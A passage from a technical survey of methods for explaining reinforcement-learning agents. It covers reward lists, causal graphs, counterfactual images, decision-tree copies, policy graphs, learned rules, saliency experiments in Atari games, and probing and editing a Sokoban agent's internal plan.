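|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The drone goes down because the coins come sooner, as the table shows. To learn such a list, the network outputs one number for each of the next *N* steps and one more for all later steps. The training target for the first number is the reward the agent has just received. The target for each later number is the number one place earlier in the next state's list, multiplied by the discount factor, because a reward three steps away now will be two steps away after the next move. The numbers in the list add up to the ordinary action value.

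In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of descending aliens, the agent's list contained a likely reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot. The training software capped each reward at 1, so Towers and colleagues read an expected reward of 0.9 as 90% confidence in receiving one. They also made a separate saliency map for each future step. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the reward on the next step depended mostly on the ball, while the reward 40 steps away depended more on the bricks.

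The numbers are still averages, so different situations can produce the same list. A list with 0.5 at step three and 0.5 at step four could mean one certain reward whose timing is uncertain, or two separate rewards with an even chance each. The list also would not distinguish the two cases in the earlier example of the three exits, because its only entry would be 1 in both. Telling such cases apart would require the belief map or a record of the full range of outcomes.

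An agent that was trained in the usual way needs retraining before it has such a list. Towers and colleagues did this by training a new agent to imitate the old one while it learned the list, which took about seven hours per run on one graphics processor. In one set of runs, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout against the old agents' 387, 1,444 in Space Invaders against 1,324, and 2,756 in Ms Pac-Man against 2,433. These higher scores show that the new agents did not behave exactly like the old ones. If an old agent had caused an accident, investigators could therefore use the list to learn what the new agent would have expected, but not necessarily what the old one did.

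### Graphs of cause and effect

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a graph to show how an action leads to rewards, which a list of rewards does not show. Each point in the graph is a quantity that people can name, such as the number of supply depots in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each arrow is labelled with an action and runs from one quantity to another that the first affects when the agent takes that action. The chains of arrows end at the quantities that bring reward, which in this case are destroyed enemy units and buildings.

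A person draws the arrows. During training, a regression method uses the agent's stored experience to learn an equation for each action and each quantity it affects. The equation predicts how much the quantity will change.

The method answers a "why" question by following the arrows from the action to the rewards. For example, building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which supports a larger army, which destroys more of the enemy. Long chains would overwhelm a reader, so the method keeps only the immediate effect of the action and whatever leads directly to the reward.

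To answer a "why not" question, the method follows two chains, one for the action the agent took and one for the alternative. Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The method uses the equations to work out the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice. In Madumal and colleagues' example, the agent has one depot, and those conditions include three depots. The method removes everything that is the same in both cases, and a template turns the remaining difference into the explanation that the agent preferred a depot because it needs more depots to destroy more units and buildings.

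The graph behind this answer describes the game rather than the agent, so an agent that builds depots out of habit would receive the same explanation as one that had learned what depots are for. The method also doesn't put the agent in a game with three depots to see whether it builds barracks. Madumal and colleagues do check whether their equations can predict the agent's next action, which helps somewhat, but a model can predict an action correctly and still give the wrong reason for it.

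The method needs named quantities, a graph linking them and the agent's experience from training. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the graph from data, so nobody has to draw it by hand, and also learns how strongly each quantity influences the others. Someone still has to list the quantities, so the approach can't explain an agent that sees only pixels.

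### Situations in which the agent would have acted differently

Another way to answer "why not" is to show a counterfactual state, a situation as close as possible to the real one in which the agent would have chosen a different action. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Space Invaders agent that moves left and shoots. The counterfactual image has one alien fewer, and there the agent would move right. A viewer can infer that the removed alien affected the agent's choice.

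The procedure for drawing such an image uses the agent's own network and several additional ones:

1. An encoder condenses the original image into a short list of numbers. Its training pushes it to leave out anything that would give away the agent's action.
2. The agent's network also condenses the image, just before it computes the probabilities of its actions. A search changes this internal summary as little as possible until the desired action becomes likely.
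3. A generator draws a new image from the encoder's list and the new action probabilities.

If *z*₀ is a compressed version of the agent's internal summary and *a′* is the desired action, the search in the second step looks for

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \left\{ \lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2 + \log\left(1 - \pi(z,a')\right) \right\}$$

The first term keeps the new summary close to the old one. The second falls as the probability of the desired action rises. Olson and colleagues compress the summary because small changes to an uncompressed one often produce images that could not come from the game.

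This procedure requires access to the network's internal activity and a large amount of recorded play. The search finds a summary *z* for which the desired action is likely, and the generator draws a picture to match, but the agent is never given the picture to see whether it would choose that action. The generator also draws only the latest of the four consecutive images that the agent reads at a time. The picture is therefore a good guess at a situation that would change the action, but the procedure does not confirm that it would.

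The situation shown should also be one that can arise through play, even if the picture already looks realistic. A Breakout image with a single brick missing from the middle of a solid wall looks right, but no ball could have reached that brick without removing others first. If the agent acts differently in that image, this may only show how its network reacts to something that never happens. The image is also useless to anyone who wants to bring about the other action, since no sequence of moves leads to that situation. The same objection applies to saliency, because removing one piece from a chess position may leave a position that no legal game can reach.

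Olson and colleagues' alternative method avoids this problem. They let the agent play 25 million steps and recorded its internal summary and action at each one. To explain a decision, they searched the record for the most similar moment at which the agent took the other action. The agent had reached every situation in the record, but even 25 million steps did not always include a close match. A distant match differs from the original in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference changed the action. With a simulator, one could instead go back a few steps and try different moves, which would keep the result reachable and fairly close.

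*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found few methods of generating counterfactuals for reinforcement learning agents. One of them, GANterfactual-RL, treats the task as image translation, like turning a summer photograph into a winter one. It groups situations by the action the agent takes in them, then translates the original situation from its own group into another. It needs only recorded situations and actions, so it can work with any kind of agent.

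### Running a world model backwards

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and use it to practise without acting in the real environment. Such a model can also show what would have happened after a different action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) argue that this isn't what a puzzled user needs to know. Someone who expected a household robot to fetch the milk already knows what would have followed if it had, and wants to know why it went somewhere else.

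They therefore added a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from the next state and the action between them. It learns from the same stored experience as the forward model, but in reverse order. The user names the action they wanted. The forward model predicts the state that action would have led to, and the reverse model generates a picture of the state that should have come before it. The user can compare this picture with the real scene to look for what would have to change.

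Singh and colleagues tried this with agents that made coffee from unusual ingredients in a small game world. They trained each agent in an unchanging kitchen, then moved, blocked or removed an object. The agent failed, and the picture showed the kitchen as it had been in training. The pictures helped people in the study identify what had changed, and users who can't retrain an agent may still be able to put an object back.

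These pictures may not always show situations in which the agent would have chosen the other action. The reverse model estimates which states came before a given next state in the training data, without using the policy. Most of that data came from the agent's own choices, so the model's estimates will often match the policy, but agents also try out actions while they learn. If an agent once fetched the milk as an experiment, the reverse model may produce a situation in which the finished policy would do something else. A simple check would be to feed the picture back to the agent and see which action it chooses.

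The fixed kitchen also made the task easier, because the model had only one arrangement to learn and any departure from it stands out in the picture. For an agent trained in hundreds of kitchens, each next state would have many possible previous states, and it's less clear which of them the model should show. Singh and colleagues point out that the quality of the pictures depends on how well the world models are trained, and that these models tend to lose information about parts of the environment that don't matter to the policy. The reverse model also has to be trained alongside the agent or from its stored experience, so the method can't explain an agent that has neither a reverse model nor stored experience.

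### Tracing behaviour to past episodes

None of these methods shows where the agent's preference came from. One approach is to search its training experience for episodes that resemble the current decision and show them to the user. This is easy to understand, but it needs the stored experience, and Wu and colleagues object that it offers no guarantee when the agent encounters something new. The retrieved episodes may also have had almost no effect on the agent's weights, however closely they resemble the current decision.

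To measure the influence of training episodes, one can remove some, retrain the agent and see what changes. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) adapts this idea to agents with several goals, such as a simulated running robot that should be fast but also save energy. A user sets the importance of each goal, and TREX looks for the patterns of movement that affect how the agent balances them.

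TREX starts by recording runs of the finished agent and cutting them into pieces of 20 steps. A network condenses each piece into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar pieces, so that long leaps might form one group and short strides another. TREX then trains a smaller agent on all the pieces, and further agents that each leave out one group. If the agent trained without the leaps is slower but uses less energy, the leaps made the original agent faster but used more energy.

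The score for a group is the absolute difference between the changes in the two goals' rewards, each weighted by the goal's importance. Suppose the goals are equally important, and leaving out the leaps lowers the reward for speed by 20% but raises the reward for saving energy by 10%. The score is then |0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × (−0.1)| = 0.15. If both rewards fell by 20%, the score would be 0. Rajapakse and colleagues chose this measure because a fall in both rewards may only mean that the remaining data was too poor to learn from.

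Each group requires another training run, and some differences between the resulting agents will be due to chance. The recorded runs also come from the finished agent rather than from its original training, so TREX can show which patterns an imitator needs to make the same trade-off, but not which experiences the original agent learned to leap from. Although TREX grew out of attempts to trace individual decisions, its results concern movement habits that recur throughout a run.

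## Methods that describe a whole policy

Learning how an agent behaves in general from explanations of single actions would be slow, so several methods summarize the whole policy in a shorter form, such as a decision tree, a few video clips, a graph or a list of rules. Any such summary has to leave something out, sometimes what the reader most needs to know.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

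A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the ball is above the paddle, and each route through the questions ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a neural network. The main aim was to prove properties of the tree, such as that it never loses a game, because such proofs are usually impractical for networks.

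The obvious approach is to record the network playing and train a tree to predict its actions. But the tree will make small mistakes, and these lead to situations that the network never got into, where the tree has no examples to follow. VIPER deals with this by letting the tree play as well:

1. The network plays several games, and VIPER stores each situation together with the network's action.
2. A standard algorithm trains a tree on a sample from the store.
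3. The tree plays. VIPER looks up what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, and adds the answers to the store.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat many times, and VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

Most of this comes from an earlier algorithm called DAgger. VIPER's own contribution is the way it draws the sample in step 2. It picks each stored situation *s* with a probability proportional to

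$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where *V*(*s*) is the value of the network's own choice and the second term is the value of the worst available action. In the five-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, the weight is 0.81 − 0 = 0.81 for the upper cell, 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171 for the middle cell and 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for the lower one. If the agent visits the three cells equally often, about 69% of the sample comes from the upper cell. A wrong move there ends the run with nothing, while a wrong move elsewhere only costs time. The weights push the tree to be accurate where mistakes are expensive. Some networks output only action probabilities, and for those VIPER uses the logarithms of the probabilities in place of the action values.

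| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Simplified Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

Each node is either a question or a final action, so the tree for the pole consists of one question and two actions. The first three scores are the highest possible, and the running robot lost about 4%. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Pong. A tree with 769 nodes is too large to take in at a glance, but a single decision follows only one path, which in these Pong trees had at most 16 questions.

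The loss in performance can be much larger. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree that can only approximate the network badly will also play badly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) adapts VIPER to several agents.

### What a high-scoring copy shows about the original

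Bastani and colleagues justify their approach with an example, simplified here. An agent starts in the middle of a long row of cells. The network moves the agent nine cells to the left and then through a side door, which earns 30. The right-hand end of the row earns 29, and the left-hand end earns nothing. One copy of the network always moves left, so it matches the network on nine moves out of ten but passes the door and earns 0. Another copy always moves right and earns 29, even though it differs from the network on every move.

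The copy that goes left disagrees with the network less often, but the one that goes right loses less reward. Bastani and colleagues prove that the drops in value from a copy's wrong moves, measured by the network's action values, add up to exactly the reward it loses. Minimising that total is the correct goal if one plans to deploy the tree, but a poor one for explaining the network, since anyone who read the copy that goes right would conclude that the network was heading for the right-hand end.

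Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that a tree is faithful. Bastani and colleagues report scores and sizes, but not how often the tree and the network choose the same action. In simplified Pong, where both had perfect scores, they used a program to search for a starting position from which the tree would lose. They found one near the edge of the screen, where the tree moves the paddle back and forth and may miss the ball. The network didn't have this fault, although the researchers couldn't rule out that it had others. They repaired the tree with one extra node and proved that the new version never loses, but the proof doesn't apply to the network.

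A tree that matched the network on every move would still not show how the network computes its moves. In the full version of Pong, the network works from images, while the tree receives the position and speed of the ball and the motion of its own paddle. If the network had learned to use the opponent's paddle, the tree could not show this, because it does not receive that information. Even with identical inputs, the tree may test one quantity while the network depends on another that always changes with it. For the corridor, VIPER would produce a tree with a single node, "down", which would copy the policy perfectly without giving a reason for the move.

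The safest way to use a surrogate tree is probably to run it instead of the network, because an explanation read from the tree then describes the system that acts. This doesn't help someone investigating an accident that happened while the network was running.

### Picking out important moments

Instead of a tree, one can show people a short selection of what the agent did. HIGHLIGHTS, a method for making such summaries, chooses moments by the gap between the best and the worst action value:

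$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

This equals VIPER's weight for an agent that always takes the action it values most. The idea is that a person learns little from watching an agent when its choice makes no difference. The table gives the gaps for the two earlier corridors, one with a reward of 1 at the bottom exit and the other with a penalty of 1 at the top exit.

| Cell | Reward at the bottom | Penalty at the top |
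|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0.81 − 0 = 0.81 | 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| Middle | 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Lower | 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

A one-move summary shows the agent going down from the upper cell in both corridors. HIGHLIGHTS uses the action values only to choose the clip, so a viewer still can't tell the two agents apart.

The gap also ignores the values of all actions between the best and the worst. Suppose an agent driving a car on a mountain road assigns a value of 10 to driving on, 9.9 to slowing down and −50 to steering over the edge. The gap is 60, so the moment is rated very important, although the two sensible actions have almost the same value. At a junction where the agent assigns 10 to turning left and 4 to the other directions, the gap is only 6, although the turn would show a viewer where the car is going. A summary made of the moments with the largest gaps might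 therefore consist mostly of the car staying on the road.

A more serious problem for safety checks is that HIGHLIGHTS calculates the gap from the agent's own value estimates. An agent that never learned that pedestrians matter will value all its actions about equally when a pedestrian steps into the road, so that moment gets a low score and HIGHLIGHTS leaves it out of the summary. The summary can show what the agent treats as important, but viewers would have to notice for themselves that something is missing.

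Some summary methods also select for diversity, to avoid repeating near-identical scenes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) objects that researchers have evaluated methods of this kind only with user studies.

### Graphs of what the agent usually does

A policy graph covers routine behaviour as well as important moments. Each node is a group of similar situations, and each arrow gives the probability that the agent takes a certain action and ends up in another group. People also call it an abstract policy graph because it merges many detailed situations into a few general ones. Building one requires only records of situations and actions, not the agent's network or reward.

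Someone has to decide which situations count as similar. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach by Hayes and Shah in which a person supplies true-or-false descriptions, such as "the robot has the part". The graph can then show when the agent takes an action, for example that it moves north when it is south of the delivery area and has the part. Other researchers use a decision tree to group situations automatically, but this may produce arbitrary cut-offs that mean little to a reader.

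Answers of this kind name circumstances and not purposes, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add desires to the graph. A desire is a person's guess about what the agent is trying to do, and consists of an action and the situations in which it would count as success. The agent's intention to fulfil desire *d* from situation *s* is the probability that it will do so:

$$I_d(s) = \sum_{p} P(p)\; P(a_d \mid \text{last situation of } p)$$

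The sum covers every path *p* from *s* to a situation where the agent could fulfil the desire. *P*(*p*) is the probability that the agent follows that path, and *a* with the subscript *d* is the action that fulfils the desire. The agent counts as having an intention only if the sum exceeds a chosen threshold.

The threshold creates a trade-off. In the invented example below, a cook either moves one row up the table or ends up in "anything else".

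| Situation | Share of time | Probability of delivering soup |
|---|---|---|
| At the serving counter with soup | 10% | 0.9 |
| Carrying soup across the kitchen | 20% | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Beside a finished pot | 50% | 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36 |
| Anything else | 20% | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the graph attributes an intention only in the top two situations, so it can explain 30% of the cook's time. In those situations, the cook goes on to deliver the soup with an average probability of (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.72) / 0.3 = 78%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds the third situation, which raises the share of time explained to 80% but lowers the average probability to 52%. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call the share of time explained "interpretability" and the average probability "reliability".

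They tried this in Overcooked, a game in which two agents put onions in pots and deliver the soup. They built each graph from 1,500 recorded games and tested three desires: to start cooking, to continue cooking and to deliver soup. With a threshold of 0.5, they got the best result for an agent that had the pots and the serving area on its side of a dividing counter. The graph attributed an intention to it 77% of the time, with a reliability of 91%. In a cramped kitchen with one pot, reliability was also very high for agents that specialised in delivering soup, but the graph could explain only 15% of their time because they mostly seemed to be idle.

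An agent that moved at random also had high reliability. In the cramped kitchen, this came from situations that took up less than 0.1% of its time, in which random moves happened to end in success. High reliability therefore means little without the interpretability figure, and a high probability of fulfilling a desire doesn't show that the agent is pursuing it. In the corridor with the penalty at the top, a graph used to test for a desire to reach the bottom exit would score 100% on both measures, even though the agent goes down to avoid the penalty.

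Both figures also come from the graph's own probabilities, so they can be wrong if the graph merges situations that the agent treats differently. Letting the graph choose actions in the game tests for this. For the agent with the 77% and 91%, the graph's choices lowered the pair's average score of 395 by about 20 points. In the same layout, an agent trained to cooperate with an imitation of a human player had an average score of 108 with its partner. That score fell to zero when the graph choosing the actions left out the partner's position, but did not fall when the graph included it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that the intention figures unexpectedly hardly differed between these graphs, so someone who relied on those figures alone could have chosen a graph that was useless for playing the game.

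Gaps in an explanation can be informative. In one recorded game, the graph attributed no intention to this second agent for about 80 steps. The researchers found that both pots were full of soup during that stretch, but the partner wasn't passing a plate over the counter. Later the agent stood next to the serving area holding soup and kept trying to interact with an onion. It had never been in that situation in the recorded games.

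### Separating what an agent wants from what is easy

The random agent's high reliability shows a weakness in the definition of intention, which combines the effect of the agent's choices with the ease of the task. In the short paper *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) proposes separating the two by adding a potential intention, the agent's highest possible probability of fulfilling the desire if it chose every action for that purpose.

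For example, suppose the original measure gives two agents the same intention to deliver soup, 0.5. If the first agent's potential intention is also 0.5, it is already doing everything it can and the kitchen is unreliable. If the second agent's potential intention is 1, it could always deliver the soup but does something else half the time.

Montese wants to use this to explain priorities. For example, a self-driving car about to change lanes might brake hard when another vehicle cuts in. The existing method can explain the braking by the car's high intention to avoid a collision. The proposed method would also show that the car had intended to change lanes but put safety first when the two intentions conflicted. This work in progress has no results yet. A person would still have to supply the list of desires, and a potential intention calculated from past behaviour may be unreliable for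 actions the agent has rarely tried.

### Learning rules from examples

Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Veronese and colleagues use it to describe policies. A person first lists the facts that the rules may mention, such as whether another car is crossing a junction. The method translates each recorded situation into these facts and notes which action the agent took and which ones it didn't. The program ILASP then searches for the shortest set of rules that reproduces the agent's choices.

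One of their tasks is a simulated warehouse in which two robots carry requested shelves to a delivery point. One rule learned for one of the robots is to go forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. This makes sense, because the robot can then pick up the shelf. Another rule is to go forward if it is carrying a shelf that nobody requested and the other robot is somewhere to the west. This rule has no obvious purpose and may only reflect a coincidence in the examples.

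To measure how well the rules fit, Veronese and colleagues define an activation rate for each action:

$$\text{activation rate} = \frac{\text{times the agent took the action and the rules imply it}}{\text{times the agent took the action}}$$

For a car crossing a junction, the rate was high for speeding up and slowing down but lower for keeping a constant speed. The researchers suggest that the car keeps its speed in too many different circumstances for a few rules to cover. In the warehouse, the rate for both robots rose during training, which suggests their behaviour became easier to put into rules.

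The activation rate doesn't count the times when the rules imply an action that the agent didn't take. Suppose the car speeds up in 20 of 100 situations, and the rules imply speeding up in all 100. The activation rate for speeding up is 20/20 = 100%, even though the rules are wrong 80 times. A high rate is good evidence that the rules copy the agent faithfully only if these false alarms are also rare.

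Veronese and colleagues also compared the rules learned at different stages of the car's training with the final ones, checking separately whether they had the same wording and whether they led to the same decisions. The decisions settled more steadily than the wording, so rules with somewhat different conditions could describe nearly the same behaviour. The researchers take this as a sign that the car's strategy had become stable. It also means that the network doesn't necessarily use the conditions in a rule, since other conditions would have fitted almost as well.

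### Putting a decision path into words

Rules and trees can be awkward to read, so *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn part of a tree into ordinary sentences. The method first trains a tree to imitate the agent, using DAgger. To explain a decision, it converts the path of questions and answers that leads to the action into text. The language model receives this text, a description of the task and a few examples, and writes an explanation without access to the agent's network.

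Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated search and rescue mission with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The researchers wrote the agents' policies by hand, so they knew the real reason for each move. Some agents explored every room before clearing any rubble, some cleared rubble as soon as they found it, and others ignored both and followed a fixed route.

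Moves that fitted either of the first two strategies were the most revealing. When the agent was exploring first, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90% of cases if it had the path from the tree, but never if it had only recorded examples of the agent's behaviour or no information about it. It assumed that an agent on a rescue mission would clear rubble straight away. For agents on a fixed route, it was right in 80% of cases with the path, 5% with recorded examples and 0% with neither. This suggests that a language model without good evidence about an agent tends to describe what a sensible agent would do.

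The path didn't help with everything. When an exploring agent was heading to a distant room, the explanations were right about its strategy in 90% of cases but about its destination in only 25%. For agents that cleared rubble at once and had a distant goal, explanations based on recorded examples got the strategy right slightly more often than those based on the path (75% against 70%). A human expert graded only 20 explanations for each percentage, so small differences are weak evidence.

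Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the agent's next move from the explanation it had written, and later repeated the test with human readers. For agents on a fixed route, GPT-4 predicted 65% of moves correctly when given recorded examples, although it almost never identified the strategy. It had identified the north-south movement but not the reason for it. When given the path, it identified the strategy far more often but predicted only 40% of moves correctly.

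This kind of explanation can go wrong both when the tree imitates the agent and when the language model describes the tree. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is not guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process, but argue that it only needs to be faithful enough to be useful. That may be enough for someone working alongside a robot, but less so for someone deciding who was to blame for an accident. The accuracy figures probably also overstate how well the method works, because a hand-written policy such as "explore every room, then clear the rubble" already consists of the kind of conditions a tree can copy. A trained network may contain no such conditions, in which case there would be no known reason to check the explanation against.

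## Experiments that change the game or the network to test an explanation

People can test a proposed reason for a trained network's move by changing the game or the network, although they can't look up the true reason. For example, if the proposed reason is that the agent is following a plan, changing that plan inside the network should change what the agent does.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers rarely ran such tests. Of the 90 papers they started from, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These 11 papers made 46 claims, all about Atari games. Forty of the claims included an explanation of what the agent was doing, but only three had further experimental support.

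The three exceptions show how much a simple test can add. One research group suspected from its maps that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so it placed an extra pellet beside a path from training. The agent went past without eating it. The same group turned a triangular formation of aliens upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the screen. Another group saw signs that an agent steering a submarine in Seaquest had not learned to surface for oxygen, so it ran the game several times and found that the agent mostly died of suffocation.

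Other claims would be hard to test. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues see no clear way to show that such a "misunderstanding" did not happen. They recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned to recognise, and what behaviour results, so that an experiment can contradict the claim.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

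Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game instead of the image, because the game would never draw the blurred patches used to make saliency maps. They used Toybox, a version of some Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object. The game then draws the screen as usual, so the agent receives a normal image of a different situation.

The first experiment tested a famous claim about Breakout. A player who knocks a narrow tunnel through the wall can send the ball through to the other side, where it bounces around and destroys many bricks. Agents often dig such tunnels, and saliency maps highlight the area around them, so people concluded that the agents had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighted area should follow the tunnel when someone moves the bricks sideways.

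The saliency around the tunnel weakened when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks to the left and grew when they moved them to the right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The original pattern did not return, even when they mirrored the whole scene. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on where the tunnel was, not just on whether there was one.

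This refutes the idea that the agent treats all tunnels alike, but the agent may still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them. The researchers also measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may have aimed at the moved tunnel without the saliency map showing it. Letting the agent play on from the altered position and recording its shots would show whether it did.

### The score and the enemies in Amidar

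In Amidar, the player has to walk along every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the score display was often as salient as the player's figure. The game is deterministic, so an agent that repeats the same moves will always reach a given score at the same point on its route, and it could use the score to decide where to go next.

They tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to 0 every few steps, replacing it with a random number every few steps, fixing it for the whole game, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down. All four changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. Yet the saliency of the score stayed almost the same as in the normal game. For one type of saliency map, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.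 The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, whereas its appendix gives significant values for three of the four. All four are weak in any case, since even the largest accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

Atrey and colleagues take this as evidence against explaining behaviour by saliency, but the map correctly marked the score, since changing the score harmed the agent's play. The map could not show how the agent used the score, or which changes would do the most damage.

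The last test examined whether the agent watches for nearby enemies in order to avoid them, because enemies had seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. In saliency maps made by hiding whole objects, the enemies' saliency had no consistent relationship with their distance from the player over 1,000 frames of play, and moving them closer or farther away had almost no effect.

In the appendix results for saliency maps made by blurring, nearer enemies were more salient, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32 for all five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed a significant effect, and it was small (−0.13). The original pattern may therefore have come from something else that tends to change with distance during normal play. For the other four enemies, though, the experiment had fewer data points, so it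 could have missed a modest effect.

Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps as an exploratory tool, a source of ideas to test. This seems right, since a saliency map first drew attention to the score. Their evidence covers two games and one arbitrarily chosen type of agent, which had no memory. They warn that repeated changes would work less well on an agent that can remember earlier ones.

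### Looking for a plan in a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, avoided saliency maps because interpreting them can be subjective. They instead looked for a plan inside the network, which may contain more information than its action values.

Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Each level has an 8 × 8 playing area, four boxes and four targets.

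The agent's network is a DRC, a design that other researchers introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each of which holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. These numbers form 32 board-sized grids per layer, called channels. The network updates all of them three times before each move and carries them over to the next, which gives it a memory. Nobody gave the agent a model of the game for looking ahead, but agents of this type solve more levels if they get extra time before their first move, so people suspected that they had learned to plan anyway.

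Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They looked for each of these in turn.

**Reading the plan.** A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a concept can be read from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it: up, down, left, right or never. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. If *g* is the list of 32 numbers for the square, the probe gives each answer *k* the score

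$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$$

and picks the answer with the highest score. The weights *w* with the subscript *k* come from training on 3,000 recorded games, in which the agent's later moves supply the correct answers.

A probe could compute a plan from the positions of the boxes, even if the network had no plan. To test this, Bush and colleagues trained other probes on the board alone, and these performed far worse. The main probes also had only 160 weights, so they had little capacity to solve puzzles themselves.

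Researchers measure these probes by F1 score, which reaches 100% only if the probe finds every case of an answer and raises no false alarms. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the agent never pushes a box off most squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used similar probes on another DRC agent and got F1 scores of 86% for the boxes and 72% for the agent's movements. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

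To watch the plan form, Bush and colleagues drew the probe's outputs as arrows on the board after each internal update. The arrows usually joined into routes between boxes and targets. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, and several could grow at once.

Some routes changed before the agent acted on them. In one level, the arrows at first led a box down a corridor to the nearest target. Pushing the box there would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box, and after a few more updates the arrows showed a longer route instead. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target, and then one route switched to a different target. Routes even appeared when the researchers removed the agent from a level, although they sometimes disappeared later.

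These are selected examples, many from levels designed to make the plans easy to see, and describing a change of arrows as the agent evaluating a plan is partly an interpretation. A measurement over 1,000 games gives firmer support for gradual planning. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved over the 15 internal updates during the wait.

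**Changing the plan.** A probe might read information that the network contains but never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the network's activity by adding a probe's weights to it:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

Suppose a square has two numbers instead of 32, say (1, 0.5). If the probe's weights are (1, 0) for "right" and (0, 1) for "never", the scores are 1 and 0.5, so the probe predicts "right". Adding the weights for "never" changes the numbers to (1, 1.5), and the probe now predicts "never". If the network uses the same information, the agent should give up the planned move.

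The researchers built 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected the levels to expand each set to 200. The agent normally took the short route. In each edit, the researchers marked squares along the short route as "never" and added a direction at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random weights of a similar size.

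| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edit supplied only the first direction of the long way, so the agent had to work out most of the route itself. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows elsewhere on the board also changed to match the new route. This is much better evidence of a plan than the probes alone. The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, probably because any disturbance on the short way makes the long way more attractive. Their success varied widely between sets of random weights.

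### Edits on harder levels

The high success rates come from levels with two obvious routes. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their own agent on difficult levels from a standard collection, where they found that they needed a more precise edit. If *h* is the network's activity and *p* the weights for the desired answer, their edit is

$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\, p$$

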